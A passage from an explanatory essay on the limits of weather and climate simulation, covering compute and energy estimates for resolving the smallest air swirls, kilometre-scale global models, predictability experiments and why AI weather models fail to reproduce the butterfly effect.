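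The estimate also treats the air at 10 km as if it were as turbulent as the air near the ground, which overstates the number of operations. The number of cells is proportional to 1/η³ and the number of steps to 1/η, so the number of operations is proportional to 1/η⁴, which equals ε/ν³ by the formula for η. Halving the dissipation rate therefore halves the number of operations. Averaged over the whole depth of the air, ε is about 0.0002, which is 200 times lower than the value near the ground. The Kolmogorov length rises to 2 mm, the number of cells falls to about 6 × 10^26 and the number of operations falls to 1.3 × 10^40, which would still take the exascale computer 4 × 10^14 years. These totals change little if most of the dissipation happens near the ground, as long as the model uses small cells and short steps only where the dissipation rate is high.

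### The finest global simulations so far

*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes running the model ICON with a grid spacing of 1.25 km on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. The simulated atmosphere has 336 million columns and 90 levels, or about 30 billion cells, and advances in steps of 10 seconds. The model also covers the ocean, sea ice, vegetation and the flow of carbon between them. On 20,480 chips, it simulated 145.7 days per day of computing, so ten days of weather would take about 100 minutes. That speed was measured in runs of only three simulated hours and excludes startup time. JUPITER caps each chip at 680 watts, so the chips drew at most 14 megawatts, or about 2.3 megawatt-hours per simulated day, which is somewhat less electricity than a European household uses in a year.

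The half-millimetre run would have 10^18 times as many cells of air as ICON and take almost a million times as many steps. ICON's speed suggests that the assumption of 1,000 operations per cell was too low. The model updated about 440 billion cells a second on a machine that can do roughly 10^18 operations a second, so each update took enough machine time for about two million operations. This is partly because ICON calculates much more than the motion of the air. Klocke and colleagues also point out that such models do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

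The table gives the time an exascale computer would need to simulate ten days of the lowest 10 km of the atmosphere using cubic cells, first if it always ran at full speed and then if it updated cells only as fast as ICON did.

| Grid spacing | Cells | Time at full speed | Time at ICON's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5 × 10^12 | 37 minutes | 2 months |
| 10 m | 5 × 10^15 | 8 months | 1,600 years |
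| 1 m | 5 × 10^18 | 7,000 years | 16 million years |
| 1 cm | 5 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^11 years | 2 × 10^15 years |
| 0.54 mm | 3 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^16 years | 2 × 10^20 years |

Halving the horizontal grid spacing multiplies the computation by 8, because each column of air becomes four narrower ones and the time step has to shrink by half. Halving the thickness of the layers as well raises the factor to 16. Klocke and colleagues kept 90 levels when they went from a 10 km grid to 1.25 km, which is three halvings. The number of columns rose 64-fold and the time step fell from 75 seconds to 10, so the computation grew 480-fold, close to the 512-fold increase expected from three halvings.

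Models with a grid spacing below about 4 km need additional computation, according to Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *SD3*. At that spacing, a model begins to resolve the violent updraughts in thunderstorms, so it can no longer use the pressure approximation used in ECMWF's routine forecasts. The fuller equations also produce sound waves, which force shorter time steps.

SD3 is a Chinese weather model. Liang and colleagues ran it with a spacing of 1.5 km on 24,576 graphics chips and simulated 205.7 days of weather per day of computing. It was a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, a supercomputing award (赵, 2026, *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围*). Liang and colleagues say that SD3 was faster than ICON, but its grid was coarser. Klocke and colleagues compare models by assuming that speed is proportional to the cube of the spacing, which would give SD3 about 119 days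 per day at 1.25 km. SD3 also has a much simpler ocean, though its chips move data less than half as fast as JUPITER's. Since 2021, a version of SD3 with a spacing of 2.5 km over China and 6 km on average has produced two ten-day forecasts every day.

Other groups have run kilometre-scale models for longer periods or on a regular schedule. *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026) describes a 124-year run at 2.6 km for French climate services. The European Union's Destination Earth programme uses a global grid of about 4.4 km for short-range forecasts of extreme weather.

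The finest global simulation, which a University of Tokyo team ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, covers eight hours of 5 August 2016 with a grid spacing of 220 metres (Owen, *How Fine Can Global Storm Models Get?*, 2026). Models with a spacing of a few kilometres tend to produce "popcorn-like" showers that are too small and too intense. The finer grid removed much of this rain. But the simulated clouds still depended on which formula the team used for turbulence (Muser Press, *220-meter global atmospheric model improves rainfall simulations*, 2026), and the method is not yet practical for routine forecasts. The modellers would like a spacing of around 10 metres for general use, according to *Development of a global large-eddy simulation model by the Nonhydrostatic Icosahedral Atmospheric* (2024).

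*A global LES simulation* (Matsugishi, 2023) lists earlier records by the same model. The model's grid spacing was 3.5 km in 2007 on a machine that did 40 trillion operations a second, 870 metres in 2013 on one that did 10 quadrillion, and 220 metres in 2023 on one that did 488 quadrillion. Over 16 years the spacing shrank 16-fold while the machines became 12,000 times faster. If both trends continued, the spacing would reach half a millimetre in about 75 years. That seems very unlikely, because the fastest supercomputers have improved more slowly since about 2013 and the energy needed would become enormous.

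Adding chips doesn't speed up a run in proportion. With ten times as many chips (20,480 instead of 2,048), ICON ran only 4.5 times faster. The chips can divide up the air, but each time step can't start until the previous one finishes. To finish the half-millimetre run in a day, the computer would have about one microsecond per step, enough time for light to travel about 320 metres. In a model without sound waves, a change in the wind anywhere affects the pressure everywhere within the same step, so signals would have to cross the whole machine in every step. If the model includes sound waves, each cell needs data only from its neighbours, but the run takes seven times as many steps.

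### What the laws of physics allow

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. Suppose that each operation in the full run erases one 64-bit number and nothing else. The minimum energy is then

2.6 × 10^42 × 64 × 2.9 × 10^(−21) J ≈ 5 × 10^23 J

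The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so this is a month's worth of sunlight. Finishing the run in one day would take about 32 times that power, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable unless the computer were in space. Accounting for the weaker turbulence higher up lowers the minimum energy to about four hours of sunlight. A one-day run would then need a sixth of the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is nearly thirty times the power that winds lose to friction.

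JUPITER's chips use about 1.6 × 10^(−11) joules per operation, nearly 90 million times this minimum. At that efficiency, the run at near-ground turbulence would use as much energy as all the sunlight Earth receives in more than seven million years.

Landauer's minimum applies only to bits that a computer erases. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything by recording its steps and later running them backwards to clear the record. Such a machine could use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but it would need more memory and run more slowly. Nobody has built a large one.

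Quantum mechanics sets a much higher limit on speed. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second and, in a volume of one litre, store about 2 × 10^31 bits. Such a computer would have almost exactly the memory the full run needs and would finish the operations in about five billionths of a second. Lloyd offered it as an upper bound, not a design. All its matter would have turned into radiation and particles at hundreds of millions of degrees.

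Valadão and colleagues write that no conceivable model of the atmosphere will ever resolve swirls near the Kolmogorov length. This is right for any computer that people now know how to build, but it is a judgement about engineering and resources, because the laws of physics do not forbid the computation. A civilisation that captured all of the Sun's light, about two billion times what the Earth intercepts, could supply the energy for the whole run in about 30 hours, even with chips no more efficient than JUPITER's.

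### Shortcuts in the arithmetic

A shorter calculation might give the same answer without simulating every swirl of air. Astronomers, for instance, can work out where a planet will be on its orbit in a thousand years without following it day by day. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems allow no such shortcut, so that finding their state after a million steps takes about as much work as simulating every step. He called this computational irreducibility. His main examples were cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change colour by a fixed rule.

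Nobody has proved that the atmosphere is irreducible in this sense, and a proof would apply only to its exact state. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some irreducible automata become predictable when one groups the cells into blocks and discards some detail. One of their examples can carry out any computation that a computer can. The harbour manager needs to know the wind to within a few metres per second, not the position of every swirl. Weather models with 9 km boxes already leave out most of the detail, as do neural networks trained on past weather. Irreducibility does not determine how far ahead such shortcuts can work, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

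Other mathematicians have found questions about fluids that no algorithm can answer. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a flow in which the path of a particle imitates the steps of a computer program. The particle reaches a certain region only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will stop, so none can tell whether the particle will arrive. But their fluid has no friction and moves in a curved space that they designed for the purpose. The question also allows unlimited time, whereas a forecaster asks about a fixed date, and a computer can answer that for a given starting state by running the simulation to that date. The flow also stores its data in ever finer differences of position, so it needs an exact starting point, and thermal noise would blur those differences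 in a real fluid.

A set of n qubits, the units of quantum memory, can represent 2^n numbers at once, so a quantum computer with about a hundred error-free qubits could hold all 3 × 10^29 numbers in the half-millimetre simulation. But loading that many unrelated measurements would take about as many operations as there are numbers. Reading out the full result would be just as hard, because each run yields only one random sample when the qubits are measured. Estimating a single average, such as the mean wind over Ireland, might take far fewer runs.

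The equations for air are also a problem for quantum computers. They are nonlinear because the wind carries itself along, while quantum computers apply linear operations, in which the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects. In 2021 Jin-Peng Liu and colleagues published an efficient quantum algorithm for nonlinear equations in which friction is stronger than the nonlinearity. They also proved that once the nonlinearity is somewhat stronger than friction, no quantum algorithm can be efficient in every case. Their ratio of nonlinearity to friction resembles the Reynolds number, which is about 230 million for the boundary layer.

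In 2024 Dylan Lewis and colleagues proved that, for chaotic systems, any quantum algorithm that produces the full final state in the usual encoding needs an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. Chaos turns two nearly identical states into very different ones, but quantum operations can't make two states easier to tell apart, so the algorithm needs more and more copies of the starting state as the forecast gets longer. The proof does not cover algorithms that calculate only averages or probabilities, and a quantum computer might still be faster at those.

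### Shaking ground

Simulating the shaking from an earthquake takes far less computation than simulating the air, because seismic waves do not break up into ever smaller swirls. The amount of computation depends on the highest frequency simulated. A wave with speed v and frequency f has a wavelength of v/f, and the grid needs several points per wavelength. Doubling the frequency halves the grid spacing in all three directions and halves the time step, so the amount of computation grows as f⁴.

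A simulation of ground shaking might cover a block 200 km long, 100 km wide and 50 km deep, in which the slowest waves travel at 500 metres per second. With ten points per wavelength, simulating frequencies up to 1 hertz (one vibration per second) requires a spacing of 50 metres and 8 billion cells. If the fastest waves travel at 7 km per second and may cross half a cell in each step, 100 seconds of shaking take 28,000 steps. At 1,000 operations per cell and step, an exascale computer working at full speed would finish in about a quarter of a second. Engineers care about frequencies up to roughly 10 hertz, which require 10,000 times as much computation, or 37 minutes. In soft soil, waves can slow to 100 metres per second, and resolving them throughout the block would multiply the computation by another 625, to 16 days, which is expensive but possible.

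A detailed earthquake simulation starts with the earthquake already under way or about to begin. Seismologists either specify where and how fast the fault slips, or set the stress and friction so that it breaks at the start of the run. The program then calculates how the ground shakes. City planners can learn, for example, that the soft sediment under a district would triple the shaking, but they can't learn when the fault will slip.

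The results also depend on how well seismologists know the rock. In the example, the slowest waves at 10 hertz are 50 metres long, and nobody has mapped the ground in that much detail down to 50 km. With a finer grid, seismologists would only calculate more precisely how waves travel through a guessed structure.

### Measuring the starting state

A weather simulation has the same problem on a much larger scale. The half-millimetre run would need starting values for 3 × 10^28 cells. ECMWF uses roughly one observation for every 10^21 of these cells in a 12-hour cycle.

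Putting a sensor in every cell would not work, because the sensors would change how the air moves. If each were a cube of silicon a tenth of a millimetre wide, together they would weigh about fifteen times as much as the whole atmosphere. Radar and lidar can measure the wind from a distance by sending out pulses of radio waves or laser light and recording the echoes. But each reading is usually an average over tens or hundreds of metres of air, and thick cloud blocks the laser light.

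The data would also go out of date almost at once. The smallest swirls near the ground turn over in about a fiftieth of a second, a time given by (ν/ε)^(1/2). A signal from the other side of the Earth takes at least a fifteenth of a second to arrive, so these swirls would have turned over three times before the computer received the reading. The computer would have to simulate this missing interval and catch up with the real weather before it could forecast anything.

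A fine grid cannot make up for missing measurements. Suppose the initial conditions are correct for swirls of 500 metres and larger but wrong for everything smaller. The simulation will soon fill with small swirls of realistic size and strength, but they won't match the ones in the real air. Adding up the turnover times shows that this mismatch makes kilometre-wide swirls unpredictable within minutes, however fine the grid is. Nearly all the computing used for the smallest swirls would therefore produce detail unrelated to the actual weather.

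Kilometre-scale runs start with much less detail than they can represent. Klocke and colleagues, for example, took ICON's initial atmosphere from a reanalysis and interpolated it onto the 1.25 km grid. The small clouds that form in the model show one way the weather could develop. For the harbour manager, fifty runs on a coarser grid would usually be more useful than one kilometre-scale run, because they show how likely a gale is.

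A finer grid helps where the detail comes from the ground rather than the air. Maps show mountains and coastlines to within metres, so a fine model can place the wind in a valley correctly even when its starting data are coarse. Modellers also use fine-grid runs to test and improve the parameterisations in coarser models, which requires the simulated clouds to be realistic but not to match the actual clouds at a particular place and time.

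## Simulation experiments: how far ahead weather could be forecast

Some weather models now have grids fine enough to simulate thunderstorms and wide enough to include cyclones, so researchers can track how an error spreads from one to the other. In twin experiments, they run one model twice from nearly identical starting conditions and measure how fast the two runs diverge. They treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast. Because both runs use the same model, any forecast error comes only from the difference in starting conditions.

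Suppose that the wind at some point departs from its seasonal average by a in one run and by b in the other. If both departures have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the average squared difference between the runs is

2σ²(1 − r)

The mean squared difference between two runs is zero when they are identical and 2σ² when they are no more alike than two random days of the same season, where σ² is the variance for that season. The error has saturated when it reaches 2σ². At half that value, the correlation between the runs is 0.5, a little below the usual threshold for useful skill. Some researchers count the days until the error saturates and others count the days until it reaches half that value. This choice alone changes the estimated forecast limit by several days.

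Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice, so a twin experiment has to use a model, and its estimate of the intrinsic limit is only as accurate as the model's error growth is realistic. If the model's thunderstorms develop too slowly, for example, errors will grow too slowly and the estimated limit will be too long.

### Where the two weeks came from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, although Thompson had given the same figure ten years earlier. In the early global model that Charney's group examined, errors doubled in five days, and extrapolation gave a limit of about two weeks. But an error that doubles every five days grows only sevenfold in two weeks, so the limit depended on a fairly large starting error. At that growth rate, each halving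 of the starting error would have extended the limit by five days. The two-week figure was therefore closer to a practical limit for the data of the time than to an intrinsic one.

In 1982 Lorenz did the experiment with ECMWF's routine forecasts, treating two forecasts for the same day, issued a day apart, as twins. Small differences between them doubled in about two and a half days. The forecasts drifted from the real weather faster than they drifted from each other, and the difference between the two rates showed how much of the error came from the model.

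Error doubling times kept falling as models became more realistic, and in the past two decades they have settled at 1.2 to 1.7 days, according to *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018). An error that doubles every 1.5 days grows more than 600-fold in two weeks. Modern experiments give a similar limit to Charney's, but they start from far smaller errors.

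### Twins with thunderstorms in them

Judt used a global model with a grid spacing of 4 km to simulate 21 days from October 2012. He then repeated parts of the run after adding random noise of about 0.01 °C to the temperatures, much less than any observing system could detect. In the first two days the errors grew inside thunderstorms and along rainy fronts, at first doubling in less than an hour. From then until day 13 they doubled about every 1.6 days, driven by the same contrast between warm and cold air that drives mid-latitude storms. They stopped growing on day 17. Only one pair of runs lasted that long, so Judt prefers to put the limit of forecasting at "2–3 weeks".

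The limit also varied with place. In the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather, errors had not saturated by day 20. Judt later divided the runs by latitude in *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (2020). Vonich and Hakim gave the resulting limit for the tropics as more than 20 days.

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues varied the starting error to find out how much further ahead weather could be forecast with better data. They ran ten-member ensembles of ECMWF's 9 km model from six dates. Errors saturated after 10 to 12 days when they started as large as those in ECMWF's real initial conditions, and after 14 to 15 days when they started a tenth as large. Errors grew in much the same way in a single pair of ten-day runs with an American model at 3 km.

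One case was a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016, when temperatures fell more than 5 °C below normal. The ordinary 15-day forecast missed it. A second forecast, whose starting conditions differed from the first's by a tenth of the usual error, wrongly predicted slightly above-normal temperatures in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States.

Small weather systems became unpredictable much sooner. Even with the reduced starting errors, those smaller than 200 km became unpredictable in less than 3 days, those smaller than 400 km in less than 5 and those smaller than 1,000 km in less than 10.

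*The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather* (Selz, Riemer and Craig, 2022) simulated 12 real cases, reducing the starting error in steps to a thousandth of its present size. The model, a version of ICON with a 40 km grid, was too coarse to simulate thunderstorms, so it relied on a parameterisation of clouds. An ordinary parameterisation slows the early growth of errors, so the study used one with a random element. Reducing the starting error extended useful forecasts by 4 to 5 days in total, and a 90 per cent cut achieved nearly all of that gain. With very small starting errors, forecasts using the ordinary parameterisation stayed useful 5 to 10 per cent longer than those using the random one, which indicates how much the limit depends on the treatment of clouds.

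Craig and Selz give the limits from this work in their workshop slides, *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*. They count the days until forecast error reaches half its saturation level, which partly explains why their figures are lower than the others.

| Experiment | Grid spacing | Starting error | Mid-latitude limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judt | 4 km | noise of 0.01 °C | 17 days, to saturation (whole lower atmosphere) |
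| Zhang and colleagues | 9 km | as today | 10–12 days, to saturation |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 km | a tenth of today's | 14–15 days, to saturation |
| Craig and Selz | 40 km | as today | 8.5 days, to half of saturation |
| Craig and Selz | 40 km | a tenth of today's or less | about 13 days, to half of saturation |

### Why the gains run out

Energy goes as the square of speed, so a tenfold cut in the wind error is a hundredfold cut in its energy. If error energy simply doubled every 1.6 days, as in the long middle phase of Judt's runs, the cut would be worth 6.6 doublings, or more than ten days. Zhang and colleagues gained three to five. They describe the growth with an equation that goes back to Lorenz's 1982 work:

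dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error energy as a fraction of saturation, and a is the growth rate of errors at the scale of storms. The term b stands for error that keeps arriving from thunderstorms and other small motions, however good the start. While ε is small, the time it takes to grow from ε₀ to ε₁ is

t = (1/a) ln[(aε₁ + b)/(aε₀ + b)]

With b = 0, this is ordinary exponential growth, and t has no upper bound as ε₀ shrinks, but any positive b sets one. Suppose a is 0.43 per day, which matches Judt's doubling time, and the initial error in today's forecasts is 1.5 per cent of saturation. If cutting the error energy a hundredfold adds three and a half days, b has to be about 0.0017 per day. Removing the remaining initial error would then add only about two hours.

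Zhang and colleagues likewise expect further cuts in the starting error to extend forecasts by only hours or even minutes. But they extrapolated this from a fitted curve and ran no experiments with a starting error below a tenth of today's. Selz and colleagues provide better evidence, because they reduced the error to a thousandth of today's and found that the gain levelled off. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues show the same diminishing returns in ICON with a 20 km grid and in PlaSim, a simpler climate model.

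All these models still simplify clouds, and the meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh objected that Zhang's group had neglected model errors. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that an intrinsic limit assumes a perfect model by definition. But they conceded that the estimate might change once the grid spacing falls below about 1 km and the model fully resolves thunderstorms. Small-scale errors usually grow faster in finer models, so the present estimates are more likely to be too long than too short, though Lorenz had pointed out that the opposite could happen. Checking this with a finer model is feasible, since two 20-day runs at 1.25 km would take about seven hours at the speed that ICON reached on the JUPITER supercomputer.

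### How many days remain, and where they would come from

By Craig and Selz's measure, ECMWF's forecasts are currently useful for 7 days. A perfect model with today's errors in the initial conditions would extend that to 8.5 days, and near-perfect initial conditions as well would extend it to 13. Better initial conditions would therefore provide about three-quarters of the six-day gain, and a better model the rest. Zhang and colleagues put the current limit for the broad weather pattern at 9 or 10 days and estimate that it could be extended by three to five days.

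The effects of a better model and better initial conditions are not as separate as the arithmetic implies, because ECMWF builds each new set of initial conditions on the previous forecast, so a better model also improves the starting state. Sun and colleagues state that smaller starting errors alone would not produce the five-day gain.

Better initial conditions also don't necessarily require more instruments. Craig and Selz compare ECMWF's routine forecasts with forecasts started from ERA5, which used the same model and data assimilation method throughout. Between 2002 and 2018, the routine forecasts gained 1.1 days and the ERA5 forecasts gained 0.3 days. New observations therefore account for roughly a quarter of the progress, and the rest came from better models and better use of the data.

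Craig and Selz also think forecasters discard information too early. Each 12-hour cycle of data assimilation corrects the last, which weakens the influence of older observations until almost none is left after four or five days. The atmosphere stays predictable for much longer than that, so last week's measurements should still be able to improve forecasts. They expect better data assimilation to provide about four of the missing days.

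The first reductions in starting error would bring the most gain for the effort. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting the error by 20 per cent would extend forecasts by a day and halving it would extend them by two. Cutting it to a tenth just by taking more measurements would be hard. The error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of independent measurements, so it would take a hundred times as many.

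All of these estimates are shorter than the three weeks needed to forecast the storm. Vonich and Hakim dispute the limit based on 30-day hindcasts with the AI model GraphCast, but they chose the starting states using knowledge of the weather that followed.

### Whether butterflies matter in practice

Some meteorologists think the butterfly effect has drawn attention to the wrong errors, those in the smallest motions of the air. Durran and Gingrich (2014) point out in *Atmospheric Predictability* that most later work overlooked a second experiment in Lorenz's 1969 paper. In the famous experiment, Lorenz put a small error into the smallest swirls of his turbulence model. In the second, he put an error with the same absolute energy into the largest swirls, and the forecast failed just as fast.

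Durran and Weyn (2016) repeated both experiments with an updated version of the model in *Thunderstorms Do Not Get Butterflies*. In the large-scale experiment, an error at the scale of the whole globe spread to swirls of a few dozen metres within 20 minutes, saturated them and began spreading back to larger scales. Three hours into the forecast, the two experiments looked almost the same, so anyone who examined the large-scale case then could easily conclude that the error had started in the gusts.

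Since large motions contain much more energy, an error that is tiny in relation to them can match a total error in small ones. With Kolmogorov's spectrum, the energy at a given wavelength is proportional to the wavelength to the power 5/3. A complete failure to represent motions of 10 km then does as much harm as an error at 400 km of

(10/400)^(5/3) ≈ 0.2 per cent

of the energy there. Durran and Gingrich apply the 0.2 per cent to wind speed as well, but speed goes as the square root of energy, so the equivalent error in speed is nearly 5 per cent. The argument survives the correction. If butterflies all over the world flapped in step and ruined every motion of 10 cm, the equivalent at 400 km would be an error of 0.03 millimetres per second in a wind of 10 metres per second. No observing system will measure large-scale winds that well.

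Durran and Gingrich's model reproduced the error growth in detailed forecasts of two American snowstorms quite well, but it leaves out thunderstorms and the instability that drives mid-latitude storms. Durran and Weyn therefore tested the idea on simulated squall lines, which are long rows of thunderstorms. They gave one ensemble of 25 members temperature errors with a wavelength of 8 km. They gave another ensemble errors that were a quarter as strong, with a wavelength of 128 km. After four hours the forecast errors were virtually identical, and neither ensemble had any skill left at scales below 25 km. For warnings more than three or four hours ahead, they advise forecasters to concentrate on errors about 100 km across.

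Other researchers accept much of this but give small errors a larger role. Sun and Zhang, in *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* (2016), agree that large-scale errors control current forecasts of whole weather systems. They add that thunderstorms make the energy spectrum shallower, so the butterfly effect also affects the practical limit, especially for smaller systems. *The real butterfly effect* (2014), by Palmer and two co-authors, describes the butterfly effect as intermittent, spoiling the forecast only on some days.

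The experiments with reduced starting errors settle much of the dispute. Selz and colleagues found that, at today's error levels, errors spreading up from small scales are unimportant on average because existing large-scale errors grow first. Palmer explains that today's initial conditions are already almost as wrong as they can be at scales of about a kilometre, so errors there have little room to grow. Once the starting error falls to about a tenth of its present size, rapid error growth in thunderclouds dominates, and reducing the starting error further brings little benefit. Forecasters can therefore extend forecasts by several days before small-scale errors limit them.

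### What stays predictable for longer

An ensemble can remain informative after individual forecasts have failed, because it only has to give better odds than climatology does. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher measured in 2015 how long ECMWF's ensemble stayed detectably better than the climatological odds, and Vonich and Hakim give their result as about 23 days. According to *Limits, Variability, and General Behavior of Statistical Predictability of the Midlatitude Atmosphere*, the starting state affects an ensemble's statistics for about 45 days, or about 40 in the northern winter storm tracks, though the effect may be too small to act on.

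Averages over a month or season are easier to predict than single days because day-to-day variations partly cancel out. Suppose temperatures on individual days vary by 4 °C around the normal and a warm ocean raises the whole season by 1 °C. On any one day, the variation is four times as large as the shift. If a spell of weather lasts about six days, a 90-day season contains 15 roughly independent spells, and the variation in the seasonal average falls to 4/√15, or about 1 °C, which is the same size as the shift.

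Such shifts come from parts of the Earth that change slowly, including soil moisture, sea ice and the stratosphere (Balmaseda, 2023, ECMWF training slides). Dry soil can keep a region warm for weeks because less of the Sun's heat goes into evaporating water. A breakdown of the winter winds in the polar stratosphere can displace the Atlantic storm track for a month or more. The Madden-Julian oscillation takes 30 to 60 days to travel around the tropics, so a forecaster who knows where its rain is today has some idea where it will be in three weeks and how it will then disturb the winds further north.

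El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years, allows the longest-range forecasts. Buoys can detect warm water building up below the surface months before the surface itself warms. The warmer surface then shifts tropical rainfall, which alters winds and storm tracks across much of the world. ECMWF's outlooks for El Niño extend 6 to 12 months ahead. They can't be exact, partly because bursts of westerly wind over the Pacific can start or strengthen an event, and these bursts, like other weather, can't be forecast months ahead.

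## Experiments on AI weather models: accurate forecasts without the fine detail

AI weather models don't calculate the forces that move the air, and most of them work on grids too coarse to contain a thunderstorm. Yet on many common scores they forecast the large-scale weather of the next ten days better than the best physics-based models. Their success is strong evidence that useful forecasts don't require simulating the weather in fine detail. It is harder to tell whether they can also extend the limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

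### From one state to the next

An AI weather model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Hassanzadeh and colleagues write its task as

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at time t, N is the network, and the step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. To forecast ten days ahead with a 6-hour step, the forecaster applies the network 40 times, using each output as the next input.

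GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a typical AI weather model. Its small version has a grid spacing of 1°, or about 110 km at the equator. It describes the atmosphere by six quantities at 13 heights and five more at the surface, or about 5.4 million numbers for each state. The network has 36.7 million parameters. During training, a program gives it states from the ERA5 reanalysis, compares its output with the ERA5 state six hours later, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. The training data contain about 54,000 six-hourly states from 1979 to 2015.

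Once trained, the network produces a forecast within minutes on a single graphics chip, but it still depends on physics-based simulation. ERA5 comes from a weather model with a grid spacing of about 31 km, and most AI models start from initial conditions that a weather centre has prepared by data assimilation, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*.

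### Why 10^30 years of data seemed necessary

Meteorologists had good reasons to doubt that anyone could forecast the weather from past data alone. The obvious method was to search the archive for a day that looked like today and see what happened next. Lorenz looked for such matches in 1969 and found that even the best were poor. In 1994 Huug van den Dool estimated that finding a good match would require about 10^30 years of records.

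The number is so large because the match has to be good everywhere at once. Suppose the weather over a hemisphere has 30 independent features, and on a random day each has a one in ten chance of being close enough to today's. All 30 would then match on average on one day in 10^30, so adding forty years of data to the archive makes no practical difference.

Neural networks avoid most of this problem because they don't need a match for the whole map. They fit a smooth function that also gives sensible answers between the training examples. They can also learn from pieces of a map. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that even the fastest jet-stream winds carry air about 2,150 km in six hours. The weather at any point six hours from now therefore depends mainly on the current weather around it, and every global map contains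 many regions of that size to learn from. For example, a network can learn how a front crosses Ireland partly from fronts that crossed Japan.

This helps explain how a network can learn a good 6-hour step from 40 years of data, but not why the forecast is still good after 40 such steps, when each step adds an error and the atmosphere amplifies errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the continued accuracy to how errors grow inside the networks.

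### Small errors that stay small

For *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather several times from almost identical starting conditions. In physics-based models, tiny differences multiply within hours, but in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, with no sign of the real butterfly effect. According to a summary from LMU Munich, where they did the work, the network would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

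Other AI models share Pangu-Weather's problem. In *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested several more, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid early growth of small differences and no sign of a limit to prediction. In others the differences did grow quickly at first, but only because of numerical noise in the computation. The models that failed to reproduce the effect this way include GenCast, which generates random ensembles, and NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with a conventional solver for the equations of motion.

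The networks are nevertheless chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from slightly different starting conditions, the differences shrank at first, then doubled about once a day until the forecasts were unrelated. This is ordinary exponential growth, as in Lorenz's 1963 model, so a twin experiment with such a network would show no intrinsic limit to predictability, whether or not the real atmosphere has one.

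For now the flaw does little harm to everyday forecasts, since measurement errors still outweigh the butterfly effect, as Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* notes. The flaw would matter more if forecasters had much better initial conditions, because an AI ensemble started from them would greatly understate the uncertainty in its forecasts.

### Networks that predict the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause by training pairs of networks with the same design on the same data. They reversed the order of the states for one network in each pair, so that it predicted yesterday's weather from today's. With ERA5 data on a grid of about 100 km, the forward network's anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days, compared with 6.5 days for the backward network.

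A forecast run backward in time should fail almost at once. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, as stirring spreads milk through coffee, so many different pasts lead to nearly the same present. A program that solves the equations backward has to sharpen those differences. This magnifies every small error, fastest at the smallest scales, until the computed values become impossibly large. The network's success seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which such mixing doesn't reverse itself.

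To find out why the network succeeds, they turned to a toy atmosphere that Lorenz devised in 1996. It has eight slow variables X arranged in a ring, like large weather systems around a circle of latitude. Each is coupled to 32 small variables Y that change about ten times as fast, like the clouds within each system. In its usual form, the equation for a slow variable is

dXₖ/dt = Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂) − Xₖ + F − g(Yₖ,₁ + … + Yₖ,₃₂)

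The product carries disturbances around the ring, −Xₖ acts as friction, F supplies energy steadily, and the last term is the drag from the fast variables, with strength g.

Because a computer can solve these equations in full, the researchers could control exactly how much detail each network received. They trained twelve networks, six to run forwards in time and six to run backwards. Some received only the slow variables and others received all the variables, with data at intervals of ten, five or one of the solver's time steps.

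The networks with the least detail behaved like real AI weather models. They forecast the slow variables well, could run backwards, and showed no butterfly effect. When given all the variables at every time step, the same design behaved like the true system. Its backward forecasts blew up, and small differences between starting states grew explosively. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

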